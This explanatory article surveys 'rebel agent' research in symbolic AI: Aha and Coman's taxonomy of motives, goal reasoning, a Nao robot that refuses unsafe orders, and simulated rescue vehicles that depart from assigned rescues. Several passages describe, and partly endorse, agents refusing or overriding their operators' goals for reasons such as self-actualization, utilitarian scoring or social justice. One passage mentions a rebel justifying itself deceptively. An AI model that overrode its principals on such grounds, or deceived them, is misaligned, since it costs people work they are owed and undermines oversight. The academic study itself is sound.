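# Types of AI rebellion: what provokes it, whom it is directed against and how it is expressed

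## What a rebel agent is

A rebel agent is a program or robot that can object to what others want of it or refuse a task altogether. The term comes from a small branch of symbolic AI, which builds agents from explicit facts, goals and rules. This kind of rebellion is much milder than the robot uprising of science fiction. A game character might refuse to steal, for example, or a household robot might decline to fetch its owner another beer. David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory and Alexandra Coman, then a postdoctoral fellow there, drew up the best-known classification of such behaviour in *The AI Rebellion* (2017). They sorted rebellion by its motives, by whose behaviour is in dispute, by who starts the exchange and by how openly the agent protests.

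### From planning to goal reasoning

A symbolic agent represents the world as a set of simple statements, called the state. For a delivery robot in an office building, the state might include at(robot, mailroom) and at(parcel, mailroom). A goal is a statement that someone wants to become true, such as at(parcel, room12). For each action the robot can take, its designer has specified what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. For instance, the robot can pick up the parcel only if both are in the same place, and afterwards it is holding the parcel. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions, called a plan, that leads from the present state to the goal. Here the plan is to pick up the parcel, drive to room 12 and put it down.

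*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes the classical planning problem. The planner receives an initial state i, a goal state g and a model of the actions, and returns a plan π that leads from i to g. Nothing monitors the plan while it runs, and the agent cannot change g. Such a robot can leave its task undone only through failure, either because no plan exists or because the world differs from the model.

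Goal reasoning removes the restriction on g. Aha uses the term for the process by which an agent keeps deliberating about the goals it is pursuing, which may lead it to change them. This ability is useful under two conditions. The human operator must be out of reach at least some of the time, because an operator who was always present could steer the agent. The designers must also be unable to specify in advance the right goal for every situation the agent might meet, because otherwise the agent could look the goal up in a table.

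Aha's group began with a simple model of goal reasoning called goal-driven autonomy. In this model, the planner supplies a plan and an expectation of the state that should follow each action. The agent works through four steps while it acts. Suppose the delivery robot meets smoke on its way to room 12.

1. Discrepancy detection: the agent compares what it observes with what it expected. The robot expected a clear corridor, and its sensors report smoke.
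2. Explanation generation: it forms a hypothesis about the cause. Something is burning in the kitchen.
3. Goal formulation: from the discrepancy, the explanation and the current state it derives a new goal, which is that the building's staff know about the fire.
4. Goal management: it adds the new goal to those already pending and selects the one to pass to the planner next. The alarm comes first and the parcel waits.

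Aha reports a test of the model on a small unmanned underwater vehicle, which can be out of contact with its operators for weeks. The vehicle had three goals: reach a start point, survey a region, and return to where it was launched. A simulated surface vessel then crossed the area, emitting engine noise and, in some runs, the sonar pings of a hostile searcher. The agent treated the engine noise as a discrepancy and explained it as a vessel within range, but formed no new goal. When it detected a ping, it inferred that the vessel was hostile and adopted the high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. It resumed its survey when the pinging stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six at the laboratory's Chesapeake Bay site. The scenarios were simple, and the designers had themselves specified retreat as the proper response to pings, so calling the retreat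 a rebellion would be an overstatement. Still, the vehicle did set aside its operator's goal for one it had formed itself.

An agent with a goal manager can refuse an operator's goal, which a classical planner cannot do. The operator's goal is one entry in a set, and the agent has to select it before acting on it. If the agent can rank another goal above the operator's, it can also leave the operator's goal unselected for good, even when there is no emergency. For example, an employee might tell the delivery robot to leave a parcel against a fire exit. A plan exists and the robot could carry it out, but a goal manager with a rule about fire exits can still reject the goal.

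Goal reasoning alone does not make an agent a rebel. Aha and Coman treat rebellion as a separate process that designers can combine with goal reasoning, and they list goal-reasoning agents only among those that could become rebels. Not every rebel needs to change its goals, either. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes agents that keep the assigned goal where they can and rewrite the plan when its next step would break a built-in rule.

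### The definition and its qualifications

Aha and Coman define rebel agents as AI agents that can "object to or even reject" the goals that other agents, human or artificial, assign to them, or the courses of action that go with those goals. The definition also covers agents that can challenge the general attitudes or behaviour of those others. A delivery robot that tells an employee to stop stacking boxes against the fire exit counts as a rebel agent in this second sense, although nobody has asked the robot to do anything.

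A year later, Coman and Aha (2018) loosened the wording slightly in *AI Rebel Agents*. In the 2017 sentence, the rebel challenges the behaviour of the agents that assign it goals. The 2018 version refers to other agents in general, which suits Coman and Aha's examples better because several involve people who give the rebel no orders.

A rebel agent rebels against an Interactor, a role that a person, a robot or a piece of software can fill. Aha and Coman mention commanders, operators and teammates, and stress that the Interactor's authority over the rebel can vary widely. "Rebellion" here includes disagreement between equals as well as the usual sense of a subordinate rising against a superior.

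"Rebellion" has a weaker meaning here than in everyday use. It is an umbrella term for reluctance, protest, refusal, rejection of tasks and similar attitudes, and Aha and Coman grant that some readers will find it too strong for the milder cases. A robot that voices misgivings but still delivers a parcel has rebelled in this sense, and so has one that leaves the parcel in the mailroom. This difference matters a lot to the person waiting for the parcel, but we can't infer it from the word "rebelled" alone.

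A rebel agent normally collaborates with the Interactor. It shares some or all of the Interactor's goals and is not meant to be adversarial by default.

A rebel agent has the potential to rebel, which may or may not show depending on conditions inside and outside the agent. Two delivery robots could both deliver parcels for a year without complaint, and only one of them be a rebel agent. The other would be what Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call a compliant agent, one that attempts its user's tasks without any other consideration. An observer could not tell the two apart by watching them deliver ordinary parcels, and would have to inspect their designs or arrange a situation in which the rebel has grounds to object.

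Under the 2017 definition, an agent can be a rebel even when it is wrong to rebel. Aha and Coman argue that rebellion can be beneficial, but their definition also covers an agent that refuses a sensible order because of a badly written rule. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, point out that the category allows egoistic and even adversarial motives. Some later descriptions are narrower. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, introduce rebel agents as systems that deviate from a user's goals when doing so leads to safer, more robust or more desirable outcomes. This makes a good outcome part of the term's meaning. The 2017 wording is better for classification because it lets an observer sort an act of rebellion before knowing how it turned out.

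### The seven Cara scenarios

Aha and Coman open their paper with seven episodes from the life of someone called Cara, then suggest that her name might stand for "Collaborative Autonomous Rebel Agent". Each episode has a purpose, given here in brackets, that they consider defensible.

1. As a small child, visibly angry, Cara says "no" to a request from her parents (developing a personal identity).
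2. As an actor in a high-school film, she argues with the director about how to deliver her lines (making a character believable).
3. As a student in a version of Solomon Asch's line experiment, a classic test of conformity, she does not go along with the majority's wrong answer (saying what she believes to be true).
4. Early in her career, she expresses a preference not to take a new position at her company because she would not learn from it (self-actualization).
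5. As an established engineer, she refuses to go on with a project unless her supervisor delays the release to fix a flaw that could endanger users' lives (ethics and safety).
6. As a teammate, she turns down a task because she thinks it would overburden colleagues she has worked with for years (team solidarity).
7. As the leader of a protest campaign, she stands up for her own social group, whose rights she believes a dominant group is failing to uphold (social justice).

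The Interactors include parents, a supervisor, and a roomful of fellow participants who have no authority over Cara. Her protests range from an angry "no" to a stated preference. She is assumed to explain herself and negotiate where possible and appropriate.

The fifth scenario applies easily to machines, since a robot can have a safety rule and a supervisor. The first is much harder to apply, and Aha and Coman ask what protest in support of identity development would mean for an AI agent. They also concede that all seven scenarios assume a fairly human-like agent with human-like social relationships, and that rebellion could take other forms in machines built differently.

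### Where the term came from

Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila, a computer scientist at Lehigh University, coined the term in 2014 while working on digital games. They wanted computer-controlled characters to respond more sensibly to players' commands, as Muñoz-Avila and colleagues recount. A player might order a character to steal an item even though the character's moral outlook in the game is "lawful good". Such a character would be hard to believe in if it stole without hesitation. The 2014 rebel agent could therefore refuse a goal, a plan or part of a plan that it judged to conflict with its own motivation.

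Coman, Kellen Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila developed the idea further in the 2015 workshop proceedings of the International Conference on Case-Based Reasoning (ICCBR). They described a planned prototype whose motivation would be based on emotionally charged memories. A robot might change its goal, for example, on reaching a place where something "traumatic" had happened to it. They called a mismatch between an agent's motivation and its task a motivation discrepancy. They also looked beyond storytelling to agents that work alongside people. Such an agent may have information that the person lacks, and could use it to decide when to reject a command.

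That remark anticipates the 2017 framework, in which Aha and Coman trace most rebellion to differences in the information available to the rebel and the Interactor. They also removed the agent's "own motivation" from the definition and made motive one of the things they classify. This widened the category to include systems whose makers had never called them rebels. One of their examples is a hand-held smart tool, built by Austin Gregg-Smith and Walterio Mayol-Cuevas, that can refuse to execute actions that violate the task specification. The longer 2018 article in *AI Magazine* also discusses the social skills a rebel might need, such as the ability to justify its rebellion with an alternative account of events, sincerely or deceptively.

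Related research uses the term "intelligent disobedience", which also describes a guide dog's refusal to lead its owner into traffic. Mirsky and Stone, who study the prospect of a robot guide dog, describe it as a more specific version of AI rebellion for assistive robots, in which the robot disobeys for its handler's sake. Researchers on both topics now share a workshop, Rebellion and Disobedience in AI. Its reading list, *Key Publications*, includes work on planning agents and a 2024 paper on using the language model GPT-4 to decide when a robot should reject a command.

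This line of work continued in 2026, when Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested both the rule-following agents of *R-HTN* and simulated rescue vehicles that may depart from an assigned rescue on moral grounds. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) cites the 2017 framework and models disobedience as a game between a leader who moves first and a follower who responds.

### Rebellion, malfunction and inability

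A delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel because its motor has burnt out is not rebelling. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) remark that a non-compliant machine is easy to engineer, since a machine that does not respond to its users is already non-compliant. To distinguish deliberate non-compliance from malfunction and operating error, they require that the machine be able to take in and execute commands, and that it reason about a command instead of reacting to it directly. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) draw a similar line in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*. They argue that true disobedience presupposes some understanding of the instruction, and warn against confusing it with behaviour that merely fails to conform.

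Mirsky and Stone read the category more broadly. They take the 2018 article to cover unintentional disobedience as well, including cases where a robot misunderstands a command. A serious problem with this reading is that such cases can't be classified by motive. If the delivery robot takes the parcel to room 20 because it misheard "12", it has no motive for going to the wrong room and hasn't weighed anything against the order. The wording of the 2017 definition also supports a stricter reading, because an agent can't object to a goal or reject it without having in some sense registered what the goal is.

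Inability is harder to exclude from the definition, partly because a robot that cannot do something and one that will not may both report "I can't do that". Slavkovik and colleagues give ten examples of deliberate non-compliance, including a home assistant that "refuses" to bring a sandwich because its battery is empty and another that refuses because there is no food in the house. They acknowledge that the machine does not really have a choice in these two cases, which is a good reason not to count them as rebellion.

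An older procedure for rejecting commands, by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, helps to distinguish rebellion from inability. As Slavkovik and colleagues summarise it, the robot runs five tests before it adopts a goal: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether its priorities and timing allow it now, whether its social role obliges it, and whether the act would violate a norm. A robot that fails either of the first two tests is unable to comply. Aha and Coman cite the same work as an existing example of rebellion, and the reasons they mention (obligation, priority and timing, and permissibility) all come from the later tests.

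A robot that does not do as the Interactor wishes is rebelling if it could have complied had its own assessment come out differently. A robot with a flat battery is not rebelling, because it could not make the delivery whatever it decided. If the battery is at ten per cent, enough to reach room 12 but not to get back to the charger, the robot can make the delivery, so declining in order not to be stranded is rebellion, however reasonable the excuse.

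## Reasons for rebelling: ethics, safety and the agent's own motivations

An agent with a reason to refuse an order may still carry it out. A delivery robot might judge a route unsafe and take it anyway because its operator has overruled the same objection ten times. Aha and Coman therefore distinguish motivating factors from supporting factors. A motivating factor, such as a safety norm, gives the agent its primary drive to rebel. A supporting factor influences whether and how the agent acts on that drive.

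### What drives a rebellion and what tips the decision

Aha and Coman's example of a supporting factor is efficacy, a term from research on human protest for a person's expectation that protesting can change something. According to *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013), older theories traced protest to grievances, but critics in the 1970s objected that grievances are much more common than protest. Researchers then asked why only some aggrieved people mobilise. Efficacy is part of the answer, because people are more likely to join in when they believe protesting will help without too great a sacrifice.

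People who expect their protest to be effective tend towards petitions and demonstrations, while those who don't are more drawn to action that breaks the rules. By analogy, a robot that expects its operator to listen might state its objection, and one that expects to be ignored might simply stop. Slavkovik and colleagues note in their summary of the framework that the 2018 version also includes inhibiting factors, which weigh against rebelling.

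*The Ideal Rebellion*, by Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues, describes a simulated drone that operators send to drop herbicide on invasive plants. The herbicide also lands on neighbouring squares, so the drone has grounds to refuse if an endangered plant grows on one of them. The threat to that plant is the motivating factor. A random draw with a preset probability then determines whether the drone refuses, in place of the supporting factors that a more complete agent would weigh.

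Emotion can be a motive for rebelling or a supporting factor in the decision. In the first Cara scenario, the child's anger drives her "no", and a designer could likewise give an agent a modelled emotion as its motive. Emotion is a supporting factor when a robot that already has a safety objection estimates its supervisor's mood to judge whether this is a good moment to raise it. Aha and Coman also suggest that an agent could model its teammates' feelings and rebel on their behalf. A meta-analysis cited by van Stekelenburg and Klandermans found that people's discontent and indignation influence protest more than the observation that they are getting less than others. This finding may not apply to robots, because their designers decide whether emotion affects the decision.

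### The motives of 2017

Aha and Coman name five motives, which they offer as examples and not as a complete list.

Ethics and safety form a single category of reasons for rebelling. For example, Cara the engineer refuses to continue with a project until her supervisor delays the release of a dangerous product. In *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) demonstrated a simple robotic counterpart with a Nao, a small humanoid robot. When a person told the robot to walk forward at the edge of a surface, it declined because there was "no support ahead". When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. It walked after the person promised to catch it. Aha and Coman also include robots that try to talk people out of unethical conduct, an idea they take from Borenstein and Arkin's work on "ethical nudges".

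Cara refuses a task that would overburden her colleagues out of team solidarity and trust. An agent might refuse an outsider on the team's behalf, or its own teammates when necessary. Rebellion strains trust, but it can also increase it. For example, people may rely more on Cara's engineering judgement after she holds up a release for a good reason. Like emotion, trust and distrust can be motivating or supporting factors.

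Cara argues with the film director about her lines for the sake of believability. An artificial actor could argue in the same way with a drama manager, the program that directs an interactive story. Aha and Coman add that people are more likely to treat a character as having beliefs and goals if it can assert itself. They cite studies in which people performed better on joint tasks when they saw a robot this way. Those studies examined the effect of that perception, so it is still a guess that refusals would produce the same benefit.

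Believability also differs from the other motives because it is usually the designer's motive rather than the agent's. The designer gives the "lawful good" game character its moral outlook to make it believable to players, but the character refuses to steal because of that outlook and need not consider believability. An artificial actor that reasons about how to play its part would be an exception.

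Cara prefers not to take a job that would teach her nothing, and her motive is self-actualization. An agent built to keep learning could object to a task that offers no useful lesson or doesn't suit its strengths. The objection is easier to defend when another agent is free to do the work. Otherwise, a delivery robot that refused a repetitive trip would leave someone without a parcel.

Cara's protest campaign for her own social group is an example of rebellion motivated by social justice. Aha and Coman concede that an AI agent campaigning for AI agents could be problematic, and suggest one that identifies with a human minority instead. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans describe a parallel in human protest, where members of high-status groups adopt a low-status group's cause as their own once they think that group better embodies shared values. Aha and Coman do not name any existing agent with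 this motive.

The five omit two purposes from the Cara scenarios, developing an identity and saying what one believes to be true. The second omission is odd, since a machine could usefully disagree with a mistaken majority. Coman and Aha partly made up for it in 2018 by including correct task execution and diverse points of view among the purposes of rebellion. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives a more recent example. After ChatGPT became excessively agreeable, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its quality checks. Mirsky counts the correction as a form of disobedience, because a less sycophantic model overrides the user's implicit wish for agreement.

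### The six reasons of 2018

In *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (2018), Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues were concerned that an agent able to rebel is harder to predict, and argued that it should therefore be able to explain itself. They give a different list of reasons an agent might rebel, with six entries.

1. Differential information access: the agent knows something the human does not. A robot helping to carry a box sees a harmful obstacle behind its human partner and stops.
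2. Oversubscription: two teammates give the agent goals, and it rejects one. An agent that a supervisor has assigned to map an area declines to help another agent move an obstacle.
3. Ethical conflict: the goal conflicts with the agent's ethics, as when someone tells it to harm a person. The ethics may consist of absolute prohibitions or of a preference for states with higher ethical scores.
4. Impasse: the agent cannot achieve the goal, because of an obstacle or a low battery, for instance.
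5. Task violation: the goal breaks a general constraint on the agent's work, such as a rule against delivering packages outside the country. Such constraints may resemble ethics but be more specific to the task.
6. Safety: pursuing the goal could become dangerous. A car might have to leave the road to arrive on time, or a drone might have to fly through a forest too fast to avoid the trees.

The table matches the two lists as far as possible.

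| Motive in Aha and Coman | Cara's example | Nearest reason in Dannenhauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and safety | Stops work over a dangerous flaw | Ethical conflict and safety, as separate entries; sometimes task violation |
| Team solidarity and trust | Declines a task to spare her colleagues | None; oversubscription concerns the agent's own conflicting goals |
| Believability | Argues about her lines | None |
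| Self-actualization | Prefers not to take a job with nothing to learn | None |
| Social justice | Leads a protest for her group | None, unless the agent's ethics cover the group's rights |
| No entry, but described as the usual root of rebellion | None | Differential information access |
| No entry | None | Oversubscription |
| No entry | None | Impasse |

Apart from ethics and safety, the lists of reasons have little in common. Aha and Coman began with episodes from a human life and asked what each protest was for. Dannenhauer and colleagues were thinking of planning agents whose operators want explanations for problems such as a late parcel, so they included circumstances as well as motives.

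### Ethics and safety

Aha and Coman list ethics and safety together, and the design of the Nao robot supports this grouping. Briggs and Scheutz gave the robot one principle of permissibility, which allows any agent to decline a goal that might harm itself or another agent, so the robot's ethics consisted entirely of safety. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, also includes harm to people and unnecessary damage to property, the environment or the robot under normative permissibility. The paper gives the example of a robot ordered off a cliff. Refusing would protect the interests of teammates or owners who don't want to lose the robot, so even apparent self-preservation can serve other people's interests.

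Yet a reason for rebelling can be ethical without concerning safety, or the reverse. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails, although nobody is in physical danger. In another, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street. A second taxi refuses to drive off-road because the trip would damage the vehicle, though not harm the passenger. This is a safety reason that involves little ethics beyond respect for the owner's property.

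The distinction is useful because the two kinds of objection call for different replies. The Nao refused because it predicted that it would fall, and the offer to catch it removed the grounds for that prediction. A similar offer wouldn't help the person who wants the phishing emails, because the assistant objects to the act itself. To change its decision, that person would have to show that the norm doesn't apply, or have the authority to set it aside.

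Treating ethical and safety refusals as separate categories creates a problem when a harm fits both. Slavkovik and colleagues would let users overrule a safety refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects bystanders, who cannot consent to the risk. They would also let users who accept liability overrule an ethical refusal. If a user asks an assistant to send phishing emails, the victims haven't consented either. The user could force the assistant to send the emails if it had classed its objection as ethical, but not if it had classed the same harm as a danger to others. In deciding whether a user can overrule a refusal, who would bear the harm matters more than whether the objection is called ethics or safety.

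### Impasse and oversubscription

An agent that cannot comply is not rebelling, so an empty battery is an excuse rather than a motive. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "excuse" to mean an argument that obeying was outside the agent's control. Boggs and colleagues built a similar distinction into their drone, which drops an impossible goal at once and begins a rebellion only when a goal is possible but undesirable. Dannenhauer, Floyd and Aha co-wrote the drone paper, yet they also co-wrote the paper that lists impasse as a reason for rebelling. That list was probably meant for operators, who want to know why a robot abandoned its task whether or not it had a choice.

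However, an agent that reports a task as impossible may have chosen not to do it. Dannenhauer and colleagues point out that an agent generally can't prove that no plan exists. At best, it can show that it found no way to reach the goal without violating one of its conditions. An agent limited by its battery capacity is unable to comply, but one that follows a rule against entering the kitchen has excluded a plan that does exist. Its refusal is therefore a rebellion, for whatever reason lies behind the rule. An agent can also make its own task impossible. For example, a delivery drone that uses up its fuel flying a crash victim to hospital rebels when it abandons the delivery, before the fuel runs low.

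Oversubscription is a better candidate for rebellion, since the agent could have done what its teammate asked. But the term describes a clash between goals and doesn't explain why the agent favoured one of them. The mapping agent acts out of loyalty to its supervisor's assignment. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a nurse robot has an ethical reason for ignoring a request for water, because another patient shows signs of cardiac arrest.

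Both lists also leave out efficiency and lack of obligation as reasons. One of Slavkovik and colleagues' robots declines to clean up a spill because another robot is due to do it. Briggs and colleagues describe a stranger in the street who asks a robot to follow. The robot could go, and going might be harmless, but the stranger has no claim on its services. Aha and Coman do mention lack of obligation when they describe Briggs and Scheutz's work.

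### The warehouse robot

One refusal can fit several entries, as the shared box example shows. In Boggs and colleagues' version, a robot and a person are carrying a large package through a warehouse, with the person walking backwards. The robot sees an obstacle behind the person, stops and gives a warning, although its current goal is still to deliver the package.

Both 2018 papers present this as a case of unequal information, but a robot that saw the obstacle and had no concern for its partner would keep walking. The danger to the person motivates the robot to stop, and the difference in information explains why the person hasn't already stopped. The same act could count as ethical conflict if the robot has a rule against harming people, or as team solidarity if it puts its partner's welfare ahead of the delivery. If the obstacle blocked the only aisle, there would also be an impasse.

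The robot's motive is easier to identify if the person replies, "I've seen it, I'll step over it." A robot that stopped only to make sure its partner knew about the obstacle will carry on, because both now have the same information. One with a strict rule against exposing people to harm will stay where it is, and the disagreement will continue. Boggs and colleagues suggest that the robot should adopt the goal of making sure the human is aware of the obstacle. Its rebellion could then last only a few seconds before the delivery continues.

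Aha and Coman write that "some form of divergent access to information" is usually at the root of rebellion, while a mismatch between the agent's motivation and its task, or something it observes, usually triggers the episode. This fits the warehouse well. But they also count subjective information, such as the agent's own motivation, its memories and its knowledge of what its teammates need. Under such a broad definition, almost any disagreement involves unequal information, so the claim explains less than it seems to.

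A narrower reading, limited to facts about the situation, is more informative but has exceptions. The person who orders the phishing emails and the assistant that refuses may know the same facts. The rebel can also be the less informed party, as when the Nao refused to walk partly because it didn't know that someone would catch it.

### Why motives differ between agents

An agent's possible motives for rebelling depend on how it works, whom it deals with and what it is for, so no list of motives could apply to every rebel agent. According to Aha and Coman, this is because AI agents, unlike people, don't all share one general cognitive architecture.

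An agent can act only on reasons its design lets it register. Boggs and colleagues describe a hand-held tool by Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas that stores the correct pattern for a set of coloured tiles and won't release a tile in the wrong place. If the tool has no other information, it cannot refuse for the user's safety. The rebel agents of 2014 checked plans against their own motivations, whereas the newer agents in *R-HTN* check them against built-in directives.

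Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared five simulated rescue vehicles that had the same planner and orders but different rules for departing from those orders. In their example, the user orders the vehicle to rescue John while Sheila waits elsewhere on the map.

- The obedient agent takes the direct route to John, through hazardous ground.
- The utilitarian agent goes to Sheila because picking her up raises its score, and John's deadline passes. The score rewards rescues and victims on board, and subtracts for deaths, hazards and time.
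- The deontic agent, which follows a norm against entering hazards, takes a safe route to John and ignores Sheila.
- The utilitarian-deontic agent avoids the hazards but still goes to Sheila, and loses John.
- The dutiful agent adds a check that John can still be saved. It passes Sheila by, rescues John and then picks up a third victim, Max.

The dutiful agent's commitment to John works as an inhibiting factor: it blocks a diversion that the agent would otherwise make.

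Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five agents on 1,000 random maps. In one condition, entering a hazard broke the norm but did not slow the vehicle. The obedient agent then completed every assigned rescue, compared with 81% for both the deontic and dutiful agents, 63% for the utilitarian agent and 51% for the utilitarian-deontic one. When hazards also slowed the vehicle, the obedient agent's rate fell to 73%, below the deontic agent's 81%. The deontic agent followed the norm in both conditions, which hurt the mission when hazards caused no delay but helped it when they did. The researchers wrote a different rule for each agent, so differences in behavior were expected, but a single rule could have a large effect: checking that John could still be saved raised the completion rate from 51% to 81%.

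An agent's purpose can also give it a reason to rebel. Mirsky argues that every agent has a persistent mission, a set of objectives that outlasts any single order. A guide robot whose mission is safe mobility might foresee that the next turn, though safe in itself, leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. The mission gives it grounds to propose another route before turning. A robot that checked only the immediate order would not object until it reached the crossing.

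An agent's purpose also determines which motives are welcome. Mirsky and Stone give the example of a robot that makes a detour for fuel so that it can work longer. Its motive is self-interested but partly serves its handler. They consider adversarial motives completely unwanted in a guide robot. In a game, however, the story might need a treacherous companion.

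## How an agent detects that it has grounds to rebel

A delivery robot meant to refuse dangerous orders needs a way to tell which orders are dangerous. "Safety" is too vague for a program to check, so someone has to define it as a comparison between things the robot can represent, such as a sonar reading and a rule about edges. Researchers have worked out several such comparisons. An agent can test an order against a list of conditions, its situation against its own motivation, or a new goal against the goals it has already achieved.

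### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz start from research on conversation. To understand an order, a listener has to attend to the speaker, hear the words, work out their literal meaning and infer what the speaker wants. A robot may understand that "Could you deliver the package?" is a request and still turn it down. Before it accepts, certain felicity conditions must hold, a term from the philosophy of language for the circumstances an utterance needs to succeed. For a robot, these are the five tests of knowledge, capacity, priority and timing, social role, and normative permissibility.

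Briggs and Scheutz wrote out formulas for the last two, obligation and permissibility. Suppose a person β tells a robot α to bring about some state φ, such as having moved one metre forward. The robot infers that β wants φ. It then applies this rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

In words, the robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to achieve φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means that the right-hand side follows from the left.

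Obligations come from social roles, and a single role is enough to create one. Briggs and Scheutz give two examples:

want(β, φ) ∧ isSuperiorOf(β, α) ∧ ¬isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α, β, φ)

want(β, φ) ∧ role(β, adminOf(α)) ∧ isAdminGoal(φ) ⇒ obl(α, β, φ)

The upper rule obliges the robot to do what a supervisor wants, unless the designers have reserved that goal for administrators. The lower rule obliges it to pursue those reserved goals for an administrator. The stranger in the street who asks a robot to follow holds neither role, so neither rule applies.

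Permission to decline comes from a short chain of safety rules. If φ is unsafe, any agent may leave it undone. A goal is unsafe if one of its possible effects is harm to some agent:

unsafe(φ) ⇒ per(α, ¬φ), for every agent α

hasEffect(φ, possibly(harmed(α))) ⇒ unsafe(φ), for at least one agent α

In practice, the robot concludes that an action might cause harm only if a designer has written a rule linking that action to a hazard. Read literally, "possibly" would make almost every action unsafe, since a robot can fall over while standing up. For the demonstration, Briggs and Scheutz wrote a rule about edges: if there is no support ahead and the robot knows of no exception, moving one metre forward may harm the robot.

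The formulas also turn permission to refuse into a refusal. They allow the robot to decline an order to walk off an edge, but they don't forbid it to walk off. A person with the same permission might still carry out the order. The robot can't, because the rule for adopting a goal applies only when it has no permission to decline.

### The ledge and the obstacle

At the edge of its surface, the Nao gave two different replies to the same order and reached each in a different way. When the person first told it to walk forward, it had no belief about the edge, so the order passed the tests of obligation and permissibility, and the goal went to the component that carries out actions. The walking script switched on the sonar sensors, which detected no support ahead. The program marked the goal as failed and stored the reason. The robot used that reason to reply that it could not walk because there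 was no support ahead.

When the person repeated the order, the robot already believed that the support was missing. The edge rule now applied, so walking counted as unsafe and the robot had permission to decline. It never adopted the goal, and replied that walking was unsafe. In the earlier refusal, the robot had said "cannot" and the program had recorded a failed goal, but the robot's legs worked both times. Briggs and Scheutz describe the robot as rejecting a command it is capable of carrying out, so both replies count as rebellion rather than inability.

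The edge rule allows exceptions, and the person's promise to catch the robot counted as one. Once the robot accepts an exception, it can no longer conclude that walking may harm it, so it cannot show that walking is unsafe. It then loses its permission to decline but still has its obligation to the person, so it walks. Briggs and Scheutz do not explain how the program turned the promise into an exception, or why the sonar check did not stop the robot a second time.

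Briggs and Scheutz also ran a similar exchange in which the robot might collide with an obstacle. The same reasoning would work there with a different rule and exception. If the person said that the obstacle was a paper screen, for example, the robot could accept that walking into it would do no damage. They also used the obstacle set-up to demonstrate a refusal based on social role, in which the robot rejected an order because the speaker lacked the right relationship to it. Only information about the speaker, such as that he or she was an administrator, could have changed that refusal.

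All of these were demonstrations. Briggs and Scheutz planned to have people rate the robot's responses for appropriateness and helpfulness, but had not yet done so. They had also hand-coded the function that picks an explanation for a refusal, and wanted a more general one.

### When the assurance is false

If the person promises to catch the robot and then doesn't, the robot falls. Briggs and Scheutz describe no step in which the robot checks whether an assurance is true, so the exception applies whether the speaker is sincere, mistaken or lying. They also describe no way for the robot to trust the speaker less afterwards, so the same promise might work again.

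Some assurances are easier to check than others. If a person says an obstacle is made of paper, the robot could look more closely or push gently. A promise to catch the robot concerns the future, so the robot can only assess whether the speaker is standing close enough, has free hands and has kept such promises before, which requires much more than a sonar sensor.

The exception to the edge rule already limits the harm a false promise can do, because it cancels only the conclusion that moving forward may harm the robot itself. If the designers had also written a rule about people standing below the ledge, the promise to catch the robot would not cancel that rule, and the robot would still refuse to move forward. A false promise could then result only in damage to the robot, which for a small robot on a table means repairs.

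The danger is greater when the assurance concerns somebody else. Suppose a warehouse robot stops because a person may be in the next aisle, and its operator says that the aisle is empty. If the operator is wrong, the harm falls on someone who took no part in the exchange. Designers could require better evidence for such exceptions, or accept them only from certain people. The rules about administrators are a possible model, since they already tie what a person may ask of the robot to that person's role.

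A robot that ignored all assurances would avoid these errors but make others. For example, it would refuse to step off the ledge even when the person had their hands out to catch it, which the robot may not be able to see. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* remarked that the demonstration switches the second and third of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank obedience above self-preservation. The switch is only partial, because the robot stops putting its own safety first once a person assures it, in a single sentence, that it is safe.

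### Motivation discrepancies

The Nao robot compares an order with rules about what it owes people and what might cause harm. A game character can have grounds to refuse an order even if it is safe and comes from the right person. Coman and Muñoz-Avila proposed in 2014 that such a character look for motivation discrepancies. These can concern its goal or its plan, and Aha and Coman add that they can also concern something it observes.

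The "lawful good" character who objects to stealing can illustrate all of these.

- Goal: the player orders the character to steal an amulet. The goal itself conflicts with the character's motivation, and no change of plan would help.
- Plan: the player orders the character to obtain the amulet, and the plan involves breaking into a merchant's house. The character could accept the same goal with a plan to buy the amulet.
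- Observed state: on its way to buy the amulet, the character sees thieves attacking the merchant. It has no objection to the goal or the plan, but what it sees gives it a reason to abandon both for the moment.

A motivation discrepancy can arise even when the agent's predictions are correct, unlike the discrepancies in goal-driven autonomy, such as the smoke that the delivery robot had not expected. The character ordered to steal may find the amulet in its case and the window unlocked, as predicted, and still have a motivation discrepancy.

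To detect grounds to rebel, an agent needs some representation of motivation. Coman, Gillespie and Muñoz-Avila (2015), in *Case-based Local and Global Percept Processing for Rebel Agents*, proposed building this representation from emotional memories in eBotworks, a platform for simulating agents that take commands through a chat window. Each memory, called a "case", would pair something the agent once perceived with an emotion. When the agent met a new scene, it would retrieve the most similar stored scene and take on its emotion. Using past cases this way is called case-based reasoning.

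They describe three versions of a trip in which the user orders the agent to go to a target location and the agent passes a box, then a driving course lined with traffic cones.

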